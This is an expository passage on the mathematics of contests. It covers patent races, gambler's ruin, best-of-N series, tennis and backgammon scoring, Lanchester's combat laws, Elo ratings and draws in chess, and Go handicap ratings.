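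### Innovation tournaments and patent races

Fullerton and McAfee (1999) used the best-of-many-tries model to study research tournaments, in which a sponsor rewards the best design. Baye and Hoppe (2003), in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*, showed that firms in such a tournament face the same strategic problem as contestants in Tullock's raffle. Jia and colleagues explain that this equivalence requires each firm to choose a whole number of trials at the start, with every trial costing the same. In the basic version, the prize is the value of the winning idea, so it grows with the total number of trials. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of 10 ideas is worth 0.91 on average and the best of 20 is worth 0.95. The prize can also be fixed if the distribution of ideas is adjusted to match.

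Some tournaments require the winner to meet a minimum standard, as the Netflix Prize did when it required an algorithm at least 10% more accurate than Netflix's own at predicting how users would rate films. *Tournaments with a Standard* gives a formula for this case, in which the contestants' chances stay in the same proportion but no longer add up to 100%. If each idea has a 1% chance of meeting the standard, a contestant with 20 ideas wins 17.4% of the time, a rival with 10 wins 8.7% of the time, and nobody wins the other 74% of the time.

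The odds change completely if firms try one idea at a time and decide when to stop. Ozdenoren and Erkurt (2026) study this case with a fixed prize in *Search Contests*. If two firms compete for a prize of $100 and each try costs $1, in equilibrium both keep searching until they find an idea in the top 2% of the distribution. This takes each firm 50 tries on average, so together they spend an average of $100, the full value of the prize. Because both firms submit an idea from the same top 2%, a firm that succeeds on its fifth try has the same chance of winning as an unluckier firm that needs 200. Ozdenoren and Erkurt mention AI laboratories that tune model architectures as a similar case, but not an exact one, because more than one laboratory can profit.

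In a patent race, the first firm to make a discovery wins. Suppose one firm has a 0.2% chance each day and its rival has 0.1%. Whenever the first discovery comes, the odds are 2 to 1 that the firm with the higher chance made it. Fu and Lu show that this race mirrors the best-idea contest, with the earliest time in place of the highest quality. If each firm's daily chance is proportional to its spending raised to the power m, the odds follow the ratio form.

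Baye and Hoppe's equivalence for patent races requires m to be at most 1, the discount rate to be close to zero, and the size of the prize to be limited. A higher discount rate enters the formula in the same way as extra raffle tickets that nobody owns, because the prize loses value the later it is won.

If a firm's chance of discovery is the same every day, the race is very noisy, since a firm that has worked for ten years is no closer to success than one that started yesterday. The standard deviation of the time to discovery equals its average, and a firm that works twice as fast as its rival has odds of only 2 to 1. If completion times instead follow a Weibull distribution with a shape parameter of 3, their standard deviation is about 36% of the average. Hamilton and colleagues' result for Weibull noise then implies odds of 8 to 1 for the faster firm, so m is 3 when the input is speed.

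## How repeated rounds turn a small edge into a near-certain win

In a patent race that turns on a single discovery, a firm that works twice as fast as its rival still loses one time in three. If the product needs five such discoveries in sequence, the faster firm finishes first 86% of the time, because it can make up for bad luck on one step during the other four. Many contests are made up of noisy steps like these, and how reliably the stronger side wins can depend more on the number of steps than on the noise in any one of them.

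### Gambler's ruin

Suppose Ana and Ben start with N chips each, and the loser of each round hands one chip to the winner. The match ends when one player has all the chips, so the first player to get N rounds ahead wins the match.

Ana wins each round with probability p and Ben with probability q. Take any sequence of rounds that ends with Ana N ahead, and swap every result. The new sequence ends with Ben N ahead. The first sequence is (p/q)^N times as likely as the second, because Ana won N more rounds than she lost. Every winning sequence for Ana has a mirror image of this kind, so her odds of winning the match are

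odds = (p/q)^N

Suppose Ana has a 52% chance of winning each round, independently of the others, and the first player to lead by N rounds wins the match. Her odds of winning the match are her odds in one round, 0.52/0.48 or 1.083 to 1, raised to the power N. With N = 1, she wins the match 52% of the time. With N = 10, her odds are 1.083^10, or 2.2 to 1, which is a 69% chance. With N = 50, her odds are 55 to 1, which is a 98% chance.

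If the odds in each round follow the ratio form with exponent m, the odds of winning the match are (x1/x2)^(mN). The match therefore follows the ratio form too, with m multiplied by N. In the difference form, k is also multiplied by N.

This is one of the oldest results in probability theory. *Theory of Probability. A Historical Essay* (2018) says the problem came from Blaise Pascal, and that Christiaan Huygens included it in the first treatise on the subject, in 1657. Two gamblers have 12 coins each and throw three dice. One wins a coin when the dice total 14, which happens in 15 of the 216 possible throws, and the other wins a coin when they total 11, which happens in 27. Other throws only lengthen the game. The odds on a single coin are therefore 9 to 5. *Methods and Conversations in (Post)Modern Thermodynamics* (2023) quotes Huygens's answer for the whole game as 282,429,536,481 to 244,140,625.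 This is 9^12 to 5^12, or about 1,157 to 1 in the favourite's favour.

Häfner (2012) used gambler's ruin in *Clausewitz on Auctions* to derive Tullock's function for war. In his model, each side sends one randomly chosen soldier to every battle, and the soldier who makes the greater effective effort wins. Luck affects only how motivated the chosen soldiers are. A side's chance of winning a battle equals its share of the two sides' total strength, where strength is material effectiveness multiplied by the highest motivation among its soldiers. The first side to get n battles ahead wins the war, so the exponent m in Tullock's function equals n.

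The derivation works only if the odds are the same in every battle, which is a strong assumption about a war. In Häfner's model, soldiers fight hardest when the stronger side is close to defeat, but the odds stay the same because both sides raise their efforts in the same proportion.

### Unequal reserves

The mirror-image argument works only for equal stacks of chips. For unequal stacks, Ethier and Hoppe (2019), in *Teaching a university course on the mathematics of gambling*, recommend an argument by the eighteenth-century mathematician Abraham de Moivre. He lays all the chips in a row, Ana's first and then Ben's, and pretends that each chip is worth q/p times the one before it. In every round, the two players stake the chips on either side of the border between their stacks. If Ana's staked chip is worth v, she has a chance p of winning a chip worth vq/p and a chance q of losing v, so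 on average she gains nothing.

Every round is fair when measured in these invented values, so the whole match is fair too. This means Ana's chance of winning times the value of Ben's chips equals Ben's chance of winning times the value of Ana's chips. Ana's odds of winning are therefore the value of her chips divided by the value of his.

Suppose Ana, still winning 52% of rounds, has 10 chips and Ben has 50. Her chance of winning the match is about 56%, compared with 17% if the rounds were even. If Ben's supply of chips were unlimited, she would still have a 55% chance of never going broke. If Ana has the 50 chips and Ben the 10, she wins 99% of the time. The better player's own reserve matters much more than the opponent's, because she is in danger mainly at the start, before her edge has had time to build up her chips.

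### Best of N

Most sports limit the length of a match instead of waiting for one side to get far enough ahead. If Ana wins 52% of rounds, her expected lead after 100 rounds is 4, but luck typically shifts the lead by about 10 in either direction. After 10,000 rounds, her expected lead is 400 and the typical shift from luck is about 100. The expected lead grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the typical shift grows only with the square root of that number, so the ratio of the lead to the shift also grows with the square root.

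For closely matched players, a best-of-three series multiplies the decisiveness parameter by 1.5, a best-of-seven by 2.2 and a best-of-101 by 8. The multiplier is larger for uneven players, since a heavy underdog needs four upsets to win a best-of-seven. Because the multiplier depends on the skill gap, a best-of-N series, unlike gambler's ruin, does not exactly preserve the ratio form.

Under both rules, decisiveness grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. Gambler's ruin has a multiplier of N instead of roughly √N because N there is the lead a player needs, not the number of rounds, and a match between close opponents that requires a lead of N takes about N² rounds. The table shows the results under each rule for a player with a 52% chance of winning each round. The average lengths for gambler's ruin use the formula in *Methods and Conversations in (Post)Modern Thermodynamics*.

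| Rule | Average rounds played | Better player's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Single round | 1 | 52% |
| Best of 7 | 5.8 | 54% |
| Best of 101 | 94 | 66% |
| First to lead by 10 | 95 | 69% |
| Tennis, best of 3 sets | about 160 | 70% |
| Tennis, best of 5 sets | about 260 | 75% |
| First to lead by 50 | 1,205 | 98% |

Playing until one player leads by a set margin is more efficient than playing a best-of series, because it ends one-sided matches early and uses the extra rounds for close ones. A best-of series would have to allow for about 2,750 rounds to give Ana the same 98% chance of winning.

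### Tennis

Tennis combines the two rules. A player wins a game by winning at least four points with a lead of two, a set by winning at least six games with a lead of two (or a tie-break at six games all), and a match by winning two or three sets. From deuce, a game is gambler's ruin with N = 2, so a player's odds of winning it are the square of their odds of winning a single point.

Suppose Ana wins 52% of points, ignoring the advantage of serving. She then wins 55% of games, 64% of sets, 70% of best-of-three matches and 75% of best-of-five matches. If the players just counted points and stopped after 160, she would win about 69% of the time. Tennis scoring lets a player win with fewer points than the opponent, but it hardly lowers the better player's chance of winning compared with a plain count.

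### The match-length term in backgammon

A backgammon match is a race to an agreed number of points. The rating system of FIBS, an early online backgammon server, adapts the Elo formula by adding a term for that number, n:

odds = 10^(lead × √n / 2000)

A 200-point rating lead gives a 56% chance of winning a one-point match, 67% for a nine-point match and 76% for a 25-point match. The last figure is the same as for a 200-point lead in a single game of chess.

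The square root would be right for close opponents if a backgammon match were a fixed number of equal, independent games. But players can use a doubling cube to raise the stakes during a game, and a single high-stakes game can decide even a long match. *Simulating backgammon players' Elo ratings* (2015) says there is no strong theoretical reason for the square root, and that the cube makes it doubtful that any rule so simple could hold.

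In the one sizeable test, the formula fit poorly. *Circular Circus* (MK, 2023), a backgammon newsgroup discussion, reproduces Jim Williams's 1998 count of about 40,000 FIBS matches between experienced players. Williams recorded the ratings before the matches, then worked out which value of n best fit the results at each match length. The best fit was 1.6 for both one-point and three-point matches and 2.1 for five-point matches, each with a standard error of about 0.25. The formula predicts that a five-point match is 2.2 times as decisive as a one-point match, but in Williams's data it was only about 1.15 times as decisive.

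Williams could not explain the result, but thought it suggested that dropping the cube would make backgammon more a game of skill. An experiment by Axel Reichert in the same discussion suggests the opposite. He had a strong computer player and a weak one play until the strong one reached 1,000 points. The weak player scored 321 points without the cube and 103 with it. When Reichert let the weak player use the cube expertly but move its pieces as badly as before, it scored 312. Using the cube well is evidently a skill in itself. However, these were single runs between very unequal players, and Reichert did not compare matches of different lengths, so his results do not explain Williams's finding.

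### Lanchester's laws

In gambler's ruin, a lead brings a player closer to victory but does not improve the odds of the next round. In combat it can do both, because an army that has lost fewer soldiers has more left to fight with. Lanchester described this with two pairs of equations. Let x and y be the numbers of fighters on each side, and let φ and κ be the effectiveness of each fighter on the x side and the y side. In the first pair, each army loses fighters at a rate proportional to the size of the other:

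dx/dt = −κy and dy/dt = −φx

As the battle proceeds, φx² − κy² stays constant, which is called the square law. If 1,100 fighters meet 1,000 equally effective ones and fight until one side has nobody left, the larger army ends with √(1,100² − 1,000²) ≈ 458 survivors.

The larger army's lead grows throughout the battle. When the smaller army is down to 500, the larger still has 678, and its lead has risen from 100 to 178. When the smaller army is down to 100, the larger has 469. Because an army's strength grows with the square of its numbers, an army half the size of its enemy needs four times the effectiveness per fighter to be evenly matched.

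Under the square law, an army also does better if it fights its enemy in parts. If the 1,100 arrive as two groups of 550, the army of 1,000 defeats the first with 835 survivors and the second with 628.

In the second pair of equations, losses depend on the sizes of both armies:

dx/dt = −κxy and dy/dt = −φxy

Now φx − κy stays constant, which is the linear law. The 1,100 fighters finish with 100 survivors, and an army with half the numbers needs only twice the effectiveness to match its opponent. Hwang explains that the square law applies when fighters can concentrate their attacks, and the linear law when they cannot, as when guerrillas stay hidden. Soldiers who fire at an unseen enemy hit more people if more are there, so a larger army also gives its opponent more targets.

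Hwang points out that long-range weapons produce the square law only if the larger side can also concentrate its numbers on fewer opponents at a time. Real fights may mix the two laws, and Hwang describes an intermediate version that the biologists Eldridge Adams and Michael Mesterton-Gibbons proposed for conflicts between animals.

### When casualties are random

Both laws make the result certain, but individual casualties depend on chance. A random version of the laws treats each casualty as one round. Under the square law, an army's chance of suffering the next casualty is proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. Under the linear law, with equally effective fighters, both armies are equally likely to suffer the next casualty. Hwang notes that an army's chance of winning is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways its enemy can reach zero. The table shows the results for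 a 10% lead in numbers.

| Armies | Larger army wins, linear law | Larger army wins, square law |
|---|---|---|
| 11 against 10 | 59% | 65% |
| 110 against 100 | 76% | 88% |
| 1,100 against 1,000 | 98.5% | 99.99% |

Randomness strongly affects who wins a skirmish but has almost no effect on who wins a large battle. To fit the square-law column, the ratio form needs an m of about 6 for the smallest armies and 21 for the middle pair. When the armies are nearly equal, the required m grows roughly with the square root of their size, as it does with the square root of the length of a best-of-N series. The ratio form with a fixed m cannot describe this, because it gives 1,100 against 1,000 the same odds as 11 against 10.

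The random linear law is a best-of-N series. If two armies of 1,000 fight to the last soldier, the first to inflict 1,000 casualties wins, just as the first player to win 1,000 games wins a best-of-1,999 series.

### Luck shared between rounds

All these calculations assume that luck in one round is independent of luck in the next. In real battles, some luck, such as fog or a bad order from the general, affects thousands of soldiers at once, so adding more soldiers does not average it out.

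Suppose that a match of n games goes to the player with the better average performance. If r is the spread of the luck that is new in each game, and s is the spread of the luck that lasts for the whole match, the favourite's chance is

p = Φ(lead / √(s² + r²/n))

Playing more games averages out luck that changes from game to game, but not luck that lasts the whole match. In Elo's bell-curve model, the two players' combined luck in one game has a standard deviation of 283 points, so a 100-point rating lead gives the favourite a 64% chance of winning. If all of that luck is new in each game, the favourite wins a 100-game match 99.98% of the time. Now suppose some of it comes from illness or poor preparation that lasts the whole match, and that this part has a standard deviation of 100 points. It makes up only an eighth of the total variance, and the chance of winning a single game is still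 64%. But the favourite now wins the 100-game match only 83% of the time, and more games cannot raise this above about 84%.

Luck may be independent in each round or partly shared across a match, and the results of single games between many different pairs would look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, an analyst has to check whether wins cluster within matches more than they would if luck were independent. Without that check, extrapolating from single rounds can greatly overstate the favourite's chance of winning a long contest.

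Forfeits and accidents that settle a whole contest cap the favourite's chance of winning, however many rounds the contest has. Extra rounds also help the favourite less when some rounds count for more than others. If the last round counts for more than all the earlier ones together, the favourite's chance of winning the match equals their chance of winning that round.

### Resets and catch-up rules

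A reset returns the score to level. In a series of fixed length, this makes the earlier rounds stop counting. A player who wins 52% of rounds has a 66% chance of winning a 101-round series, but only a 55% chance if the score is reset after the first 90. In gambler's ruin, where the first side to get N rounds ahead wins, resets that come at random, regardless of the score, leave the odds unchanged. One side must still get N ahead after the last reset, so the match takes longer.

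Catch-up rules help whoever is behind, which can stop extra rounds from adding to the stronger player's advantage. Suppose Ana's 52% chance of winning a round falls by one percentage point for every round she leads by, and rises by one point for every round she trails by. When she is two ahead, the next round is even, so the score tends to drift back towards a lead of two. Luck typically moves it about five rounds either side of that. She finishes ahead about 65% of the time, whether the series lasts 201 rounds or 2,001. Without the rule, she would have a 96% chance of winning the longer series.

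If the winner must get 10 rounds ahead, the same rule instead raises Ana's chance of winning the match from 69% to about 75%. At the balancing point she leads by two, so she needs a net gain of eight more rounds to win, while Ben needs a net gain of twelve.

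## The Elo curve in chess, including draws

Chess is the easiest contest in which to check these curves, because millions of its games have a known result and a published rating for each player. Elo's formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400))

A lead of 100 rating points gives an expected score of 64%, 200 points 76%, 400 points 91% and 800 points 99%. Because a draw counts as half a win, a player could score 76% over 100 games with 76 wins and 24 losses, or with 52 wins and 48 draws.

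FIDE's calculations differ slightly from this formula. The table in its rating regulations (FIDE, 2023) is closer to Elo's original bell curve. It gives 92% for a 400-point lead and 100% for any lead above 735.

### How results change a rating

After a game, a player's rating changes by

K × (score − expected score)

where the score is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. K controls how fast ratings move. FIDE sets it at 40 for newcomers, 20 for most players below 2,400 and 10 for anyone who has reached 2,400.

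Suppose Ana, rated 2,000, plays Ben, rated 1,800, and both have a K of 20. Ana's expected score is 0.76. If she wins, she gains 20 × 0.24 = 4.8 points and Ben loses 4.8. If Ben wins, he gains 15.2 points and Ana loses 15.2. A draw moves 5.2 points from Ana to Ben.

If Ana really scores 76% against Ben, these changes cancel out on average. If she scores only 70%, she loses an average of 1.2 points per game at first. If they keep playing only each other, her lead will shrink towards 147 points, where the formula gives 70%.

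This update rule gives a reason to prefer the logistic curve to Elo's bell curve. Holý and Černý (2026) prove in *Score-Driven Rating System for Sports* that the logistic curve is the only one for which the rule always moves the ratings in the direction that most quickly raises the probability of the result just observed.

### Converting Elo points into decisiveness

The Elo curve is equally steep in every game that uses the 400-point scale. Extra noise brings the players' ratings closer together without changing the curve, as in the Heidelberg economists' coin-toss benchmark. To compare the decisiveness of two games, we therefore have to measure how many points a real improvement is worth in each, or how widely the players' ratings spread.

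Suppose one player has r times the other's input, and the contest follows the ratio form. The odds are r^m, and on the Elo scale they are 10^(lead/400). Setting the two equal gives

lead = 400 × m × log10(r)

The logarithm of 2 is about 0.301, so each doubling of the input is worth about 120 × m points.

| m | Points per doubling | Points per tenfold increase | Input ratio needed for a 200-point lead |
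|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 200 | 10 to 1 |
| 1 | 120 | 400 | 3.2 to 1 |
| 3 | 361 | 1,200 | 1.5 to 1 |

A rating gain can also be converted back into m. If players who doubled their training time gained 60 points on average, m would be 0.5 for training time. Researchers can use the same method to measure how much computing power helps a game-playing program. m is constant only if every doubling adds the same number of points. If the first doubling adds 100 points and the fifth adds 20, m falls as the input grows.

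An improvement that every player shares is worth no points at all, because it leaves every lead unchanged.

### How well the curve fits tournament games

*Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* tested the formula on 3.92 million classical games (the slow form of tournament chess) played from March 2015 to November 2023 between players rated at least 1,500. Its model let the chances of a win, draw and loss vary flexibly with both ratings, not just with the gap between them. The table shows the favourite's fitted score in the 2.9 million games played before the Covid pandemic, averaged over playing White and playing Black.

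| Lead | Elo formula | Average rating 1,700 | Average rating 2,000 | Average rating 2,300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57.1% | 54.7% | 55.4% | 55.7% |
| 100 | 64.0% | 59.3% | 60.7% | 61.4% |
| 150 | 70.3% | 63.7% | 65.7% | 67.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% | 67.8% | 70.3% | 72.3% |

The formula overstates the favourite's score throughout. Favourites with a published lead of 200 points scored what the formula predicts for a smaller lead: about 167 points when the average rating was 2,300, 150 at 2,000 and 129 at 1,700.

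Errors in the published ratings could explain this, even if chess is no noisier than the formula assumes. A player with a large rating lead is more likely than not to be overrated, or to have an underrated opponent. Suppose that the true gaps between opponents have a standard deviation of 150 points, and that each rating has an independent error with a standard deviation of 60. A 200-point rating lead would then be a true lead of about 150 points on average, which matches the results of the games at 2,000. An analyst who estimates decisiveness from error-prone measurements of strength will underestimate it for the same reason.

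Rating gaps were probably also too large at the lower end of the scale. In March 2024 FIDE raised ratings below 2,000 because it was concerned they had fallen too low. A player rated 1,700 received 120 extra points and a player rated 2,000 received none, so the gap between them shrank from 300 points to 180, or 60% of its former size. This is close to the 65% that the pre-pandemic games imply for players rated around 1,700.

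The shape of the curve is harder to determine than its slope. In 2002 the chess statistician Jeff Sonas analysed a large sample of FIDE-rated games between strong players. According to *Opponent Indifference in Rating Systems* (Bodwin and Zhang, 2022), he found that a straight line fitted the results as well as the logistic curve did. His line rises steadily up to a rating lead of 400 points and is flat beyond that. When he included weaker players in a 2011 analysis, the logistic curve seemed to fit better.

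The newer data match Sonas's results for strong players, at least for small leads. At an average rating of 2,300, each extra 50 points of lead adds between 5.3 and 5.7 percentage points to the expected score. A straight line and a logistic curve with a gentler slope both fit all four values in that column to within 0.4 percentage points. They differ clearly only at larger leads, where the straight line has to stop before it reaches 100%.

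Bodwin and Zhang give another argument for the straight line. Suppose Ana is underrated and can choose her opponents. On a straight line, her average gain per game depends only on how underrated she is, because the opponent's rating cancels out. On the logistic curve, she gains most by choosing opponents halfway between her published rating and her true one. But a straight line cannot represent a game with many levels of skill. If Ana scores 75% against Ben and Ben scores 75% against Carla, the line gives Ana 100% against Carla, so it cannot give her a higher score against a fourth player who is as far below Carla as Carla is below Ben.

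### How draws shrink the favourite's lead

If a fraction d of games end in draws, and the favourite wins a fraction p of the others, then

expected score = 0.5 + (1 − d) × (p − 0.5)

Draws therefore reduce the favourite's margin above 50% in proportion to their frequency. The table shows the effect on a favourite who wins three decided games for every one lost. The last column gives the largest lead possible at each draw rate, which is that of a player who never loses.

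| Share of games drawn | Expected score with 3 to 1 odds | Lead in Elo points | Largest possible lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 191 | no limit |
| 25% | 69% | 137 | 338 |
| 50% | 62.5% | 89 | 191 |
| 95% | 51.3% | 9 | 17 |

What happens after a draw can thus change how decisive a contest is. Suppose that doubling the input gives a player 3 to 1 odds in decided games, but 95% of games end in draws. If a draw splits the prize, expected score is the right measure, and the doubling is worth 9 Elo points, so m is 0.07. If the contest has to produce a winner and the players replay every draw until somebody wins, the doubling is worth 191 points, and m is 1.6.

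For this reason, studies that leave out draws find a larger advantage for the stronger player. Acher and Esnault (2016), in *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines*, collected 4.78 million games and found that a player with a 100-point lead won 70% of those that were not draws. If 30% of such games were draws, the player's expected score would be 64%, the same as in Elo's formula. If half were draws, it would be 60%.

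Elo's formula gives no separate probability for a draw. Szczecinski and Djebbi identified a hidden assumption that explains how the system treats draws. If the favourite's expected score is p, the favourite wins with probability p², loses with probability (1 − p)² and draws otherwise, as if each game were two short games and a draw meant that each player won one. Under this assumption, equal players would draw half of their games against each other.

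Tournament results do not fit this assumption. Before the pandemic, equally rated opponents drew 27% of games at a rating of 1,700 and 40% at 2,300. For a 200-point lead, the assumption gives 58% wins, 36% draws and 6% losses. The actual figures at an average rating of 2,000 were about 58% wins, 24% draws and 18% losses, so the underdog won three times as often as the assumption implies.

### Why strong players draw more

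Strong players draw with each other more often because they make fewer mistakes and are better at neutralising each other's plans. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* fits a model with this effect to 24,888 games from the US Open tournaments of 2006 to 2019. In the model, the odds of winning rather than losing depend on the difference in strength and on who has White, while the chance of a draw also grows with the players' average strength. Two players rated 1,500 draw 24% of the time. For two players rated about 1,850, the paper gives 49%, but this appears to be an arithmetical slip, because its own formula and estimates give 28%. The larger study also found a rate of about 28% at that level.

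More draws among strong players do not necessarily flatten the Elo curve, because ratings adjust to the scores players achieve. Strong players must win more games per loss to earn the same rating lead. In the pre-pandemic games, a favourite with a 200-point lead won about 2.7 games for each loss at an average rating of 1,700, and about 4.4 at 2,300. Without draws, these ratios would give expected scores of 73% and 82%. With draws counted, the scores were 68% and 72%.

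Draws are extremely common in top-level correspondence chess, where players can have weeks for a move and most events allow them to consult chess programs far stronger than any human. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (Glickman, 2025) analysed 392,658 games by 8,976 players from the International Correspondence Chess Federation, completed between 2016 and early 2022. About 95% of games between the federation's top players ended in draws. In the version of Glickman's model that predicted results best, the chance of a draw between equal players rises from 42% at a rating of 1,500 to 95% at 2,500.

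Whether the players' average rating is 1,500 or 2,500, a player 200 points stronger than the opponent on that model's scale has win-to-loss odds of about 3.2 to 1. The stronger player's expected score is 66% at an average of 1,500 but only 51.5% at 2,500, where most games are drawn. Elo ratings barely move when draws are so common. A top player who wins 4% of games, loses 1% and draws the rest against opponents who all have the same rating will settle only 10 points above them.

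Skill still strongly affects who wins the games that are not drawn. Glickman tested a version of the model on 17,414 games, of which 70% were draws. The model predicted the winner correctly in 85% of the 5,149 decisive games. Many of these games were between weaker or unequal players, so the figure does not apply to two closely matched experts.

The federation has used Glickman's system since 2023, but not with the estimates that best predicted results. Those estimates would have raised many players' ratings from around 2,400 to above 3,000, partly because they let ratings change too much between quarters, and officials expected members to reject such high ratings. The official version assumes that equal players draw 60% of games at 1,500 and 80% at 2,500. This makes draws change top players' ratings more, but it also makes predictions somewhat less accurate.

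### A sudden rise in draws

*Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* found that in ordinary tournament chess, draws rose from 24% of classical games before the pandemic to 28% after it. Stockfish 12, a free chess program much stronger than its predecessor, came out in September 2020. Better preparation with such programs is a plausible cause, but the data do not record who used them, and other habits may also have changed during the pandemic.

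For a favourite with a 200-point lead at an average rating of 2,000, wins fell by 5.2 percentage points, draws rose by 4.7 and losses rose by 0.5. The expected score fell by 2.9 percentage points. If the odds in decided games had stayed the same, the extra draws would have lowered the expected score by about 1.2 percentage points, less than half of the actual fall. Among pairs of players who met both before and after the pandemic, the expected score fell by only 0.6 percentage points. Much of the fall may therefore reflect changes in who played whom, or in how accurate the players' ratings were.

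The median rating slipped only slightly, from 1,951 to 1,928, even though players rated 2,000 after the pandemic drew about as often as players rated 2,144 had before it. If the extra draws do reflect better play, nearly everyone improved together, which Elo ratings cannot show because they measure only differences between players.

### Time controls

Less thinking time should make chess noisier, because players make more mistakes. But more mistakes also mean fewer draws, which increases the favourite's expected score. Faster play could therefore raise that score overall, even if the favourite wins a smaller share of the games that aren't drawn. Suppose a favourite in slow chess has win-to-loss odds of 4 to 1 and draws half of all games, for an expected score of 65%. If faster play cuts the odds to 3 to 1 and the share of draws to 20%, the expected score rises to 70%.

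Correspondence chess fits the expectation that slower games produce more draws, but its players have computer help, so thinking time may not be the main reason for the draws. To isolate the effect of time, a study would have to compare the same players at several speeds and record wins, draws and losses separately.

FIDE keeps separate ratings for classical, rapid and blitz chess, from slowest to fastest. A 100-point lead means an expected score of 64% in each, but one player can have a large lead over another in blitz and none in classical. ChessBase's *Total Chess proposes unified rating system* (2026) describes a proposal to combine the three ratings into one measure of all-round strength. The combined rating would predict a game at one speed less well than the separate rating for that speed if the gap between the players differs across speeds.

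The boundary between these categories is also changing. FIDE requires rated classical games to give each player at least 120 minutes for 60 moves if either player is rated 2,400 or higher, 90 minutes if either has reached 1,800, and 60 minutes otherwise. ChessBase's *FIDE General Assembly adopts resolution on shorter time controls* (2026) reports that FIDE plans to make 60 minutes plus 30 seconds per move (90 minutes over 60 moves) a standard classical time control, and is considering wider use of 45 minutes plus 30 seconds per move (75 minutes over 60 moves). If faster games change draw rates or the odds in decisive games, classical ratings from before and after the change will not measure quite the same skill.

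### Very large leads

For most players, FIDE counts any rating lead above 400 points as 400. *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* (2025) explains that a grandmaster with a K of 10 therefore used to gain 0.8 points for beating even a beginner. If the grandmaster's true expected score was 99%, each such game raised their rating by an average of 0.7 points, even if their play did not improve.

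In October 2025 FIDE ended the cap for players rated 2,650 and above, a group of about 70 grandmasters. Its chief executive, Emil Sutovsky, wrote "No more farming" in a post quoted in ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*. A grandmaster rated 2,700 who beats an opponent rated 2,200 now gains 0.4 points, because the table gives 96% for a 500-point lead. The cap still applies to the opponent, whose expected score is 8%, so the two expected scores add up to 104%. With a K of 20, the opponent loses 1.6 points.

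Under a different rule for rapid and blitz, in force since December 2024, FIDE does not rate games with a rating gap of 600 points or more if either player is rated above 2,600 (FIDE, 2024).

When the rating gap exceeds 735 points, the uncapped table gives the grandmaster nothing for a win and deducts 10 points for a loss. Upsets of that size happen. Acher and Esnault's collection includes a win by a player rated 2,018 over former world champion Viswanathan Anand, rated 2,794. For that 776-point gap, the logistic formula gives the weaker player an expected score of about 1/88, which FIDE's table rounds to zero.

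## Go ratings, handicap stones and results one rating cannot predict

A chess rating lead indicates only how often the stronger player wins, but Go players have a second measure of skill. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones to surround territory, and a weaker player can start with extra stones on the board. The number of extra stones that makes the game even measures the gap in skill, even if nobody knows how often the stronger player would win without extra stones.

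### A handicap stone as a unit of skill

Amateur grades run from about 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan up to 7 dan. One grade is worth roughly one stone, so a 3 dan who gives a 1 dan a two-stone handicap should win about half their games. Professionals have a separate dan scale with much smaller steps.

The European Go Federation turns these grades into ratings at 100 points per grade. A 10 kyu has a rating of about 1,100, a 1 dan 2,100 and a 7 dan 2,700. In handicap games, the European Go Database, which holds the federation's tournament results, counts H stones as 100 × (H − 0.5) points. The formula subtracts half a stone because White normally receives extra points, called komi, to make up for Black's first move. A "one-stone" handicap only removes komi, which is worth half a stone, and a two-stone handicap is worth one and a half stones.

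Dave de Vos, a Dutch player who analysed the federation's records, found that this rule held up fairly well. When the handicap matched the rating difference, the win rate was close to 50%, although there are fewer handicap games and the figures are noisier. Players usually get one stone per grade, which is half a stone less than the rule requires. *Probability of Win* (2020), an analysis of handicap games from 1996 to 2018, therefore gives Black an expected win rate of 45% at any grade. But it also found that the actual rates for players between 10 and 15 kyu had changed substantially over the years, so the unit is less stable among weak players.

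### The European formulas

From 1998 to 2021 the federation gave the weaker player a winning chance of

p = 1 / (1 + e^(D/a))

where D is the rating difference. This is the difference form with k = 1/a, except that a depends on the weaker player's rating. It falls in a straight line from 200 at 20 kyu to 70 at 7 dan, because, as the database's documentation explains, stronger players play more consistently. (The full formula also subtracted 0.8 percentage points from both players' chances, to stop ratings from drifting down over time.)

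The federation changed its algorithm on 4 April 2021, according to the European Go Database's *The official database of Go tournaments in Europe*. The new version, as the open-source software library skillratings implements it, gives each player a strength of −7 × ln(3,300 − rating) and applies the logistic curve to the difference. The logarithms cancel, which leaves

odds = ((3,300 − r2) / (3,300 − r1))^7

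where r1 and r2 are the two ratings. This is the ratio form with m = 7, if we take the input to be one divided by the player's distance from 3,300. A player who is half as far from 3,300 as the opponent has odds of 2^7, or 128 to 1.

Near the bottom of the scale, a 9 kyu is 2,100 points below 3,300 and a 10 kyu is 2,200 below, so the 9 kyu's odds of beating the 10 kyu are (2,200/2,100)^7, or 1.38 to 1. A 7 dan's odds of beating a 6 dan, also one grade lower, are (700/600)^7, or 2.94 to 1. The last column of the table converts the current formula's odds to the chess scale.

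| One grade apart | Stronger player wins, old formula | Stronger player wins, current formula | Equivalent lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 kyu against 20 kyu | 62.2% | 55.5% | 39 |
| 9 kyu against 10 kyu | 66.1% | 58.1% | 57 |
| 4 kyu against 5 kyu | 69.0% | 60.5% | 74 |
| 1 dan against 1 kyu | 72.2% | 63.7% | 97 |
| 5 dan against 4 dan | 76.4% | 69.5% | 143 |
| 7 dan against 6 dan | 79.1% | 74.6% | 187 |

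Under the current formula, one stone is worth almost five times as many Elo points at the top of the amateur scale as at 20 kyu. The combined random variation in two players' performances has a standard deviation of about 8 stones near 20 kyu, where a beginner can lose a one-stone advantage many times over in a single game, and 1.7 stones at 6 or 7 dan.

Something similar seems to happen in chess when the stronger player starts without a pawn. François Labelle (2021), in *Elo Win Probability Calculator*, fitted a curve to limited data from a grandmaster's estimates and the results of handicap matches. On that curve, a pawn is worth about 70 Elo points to players rated 1,000 and about 190 to players rated 2,000.

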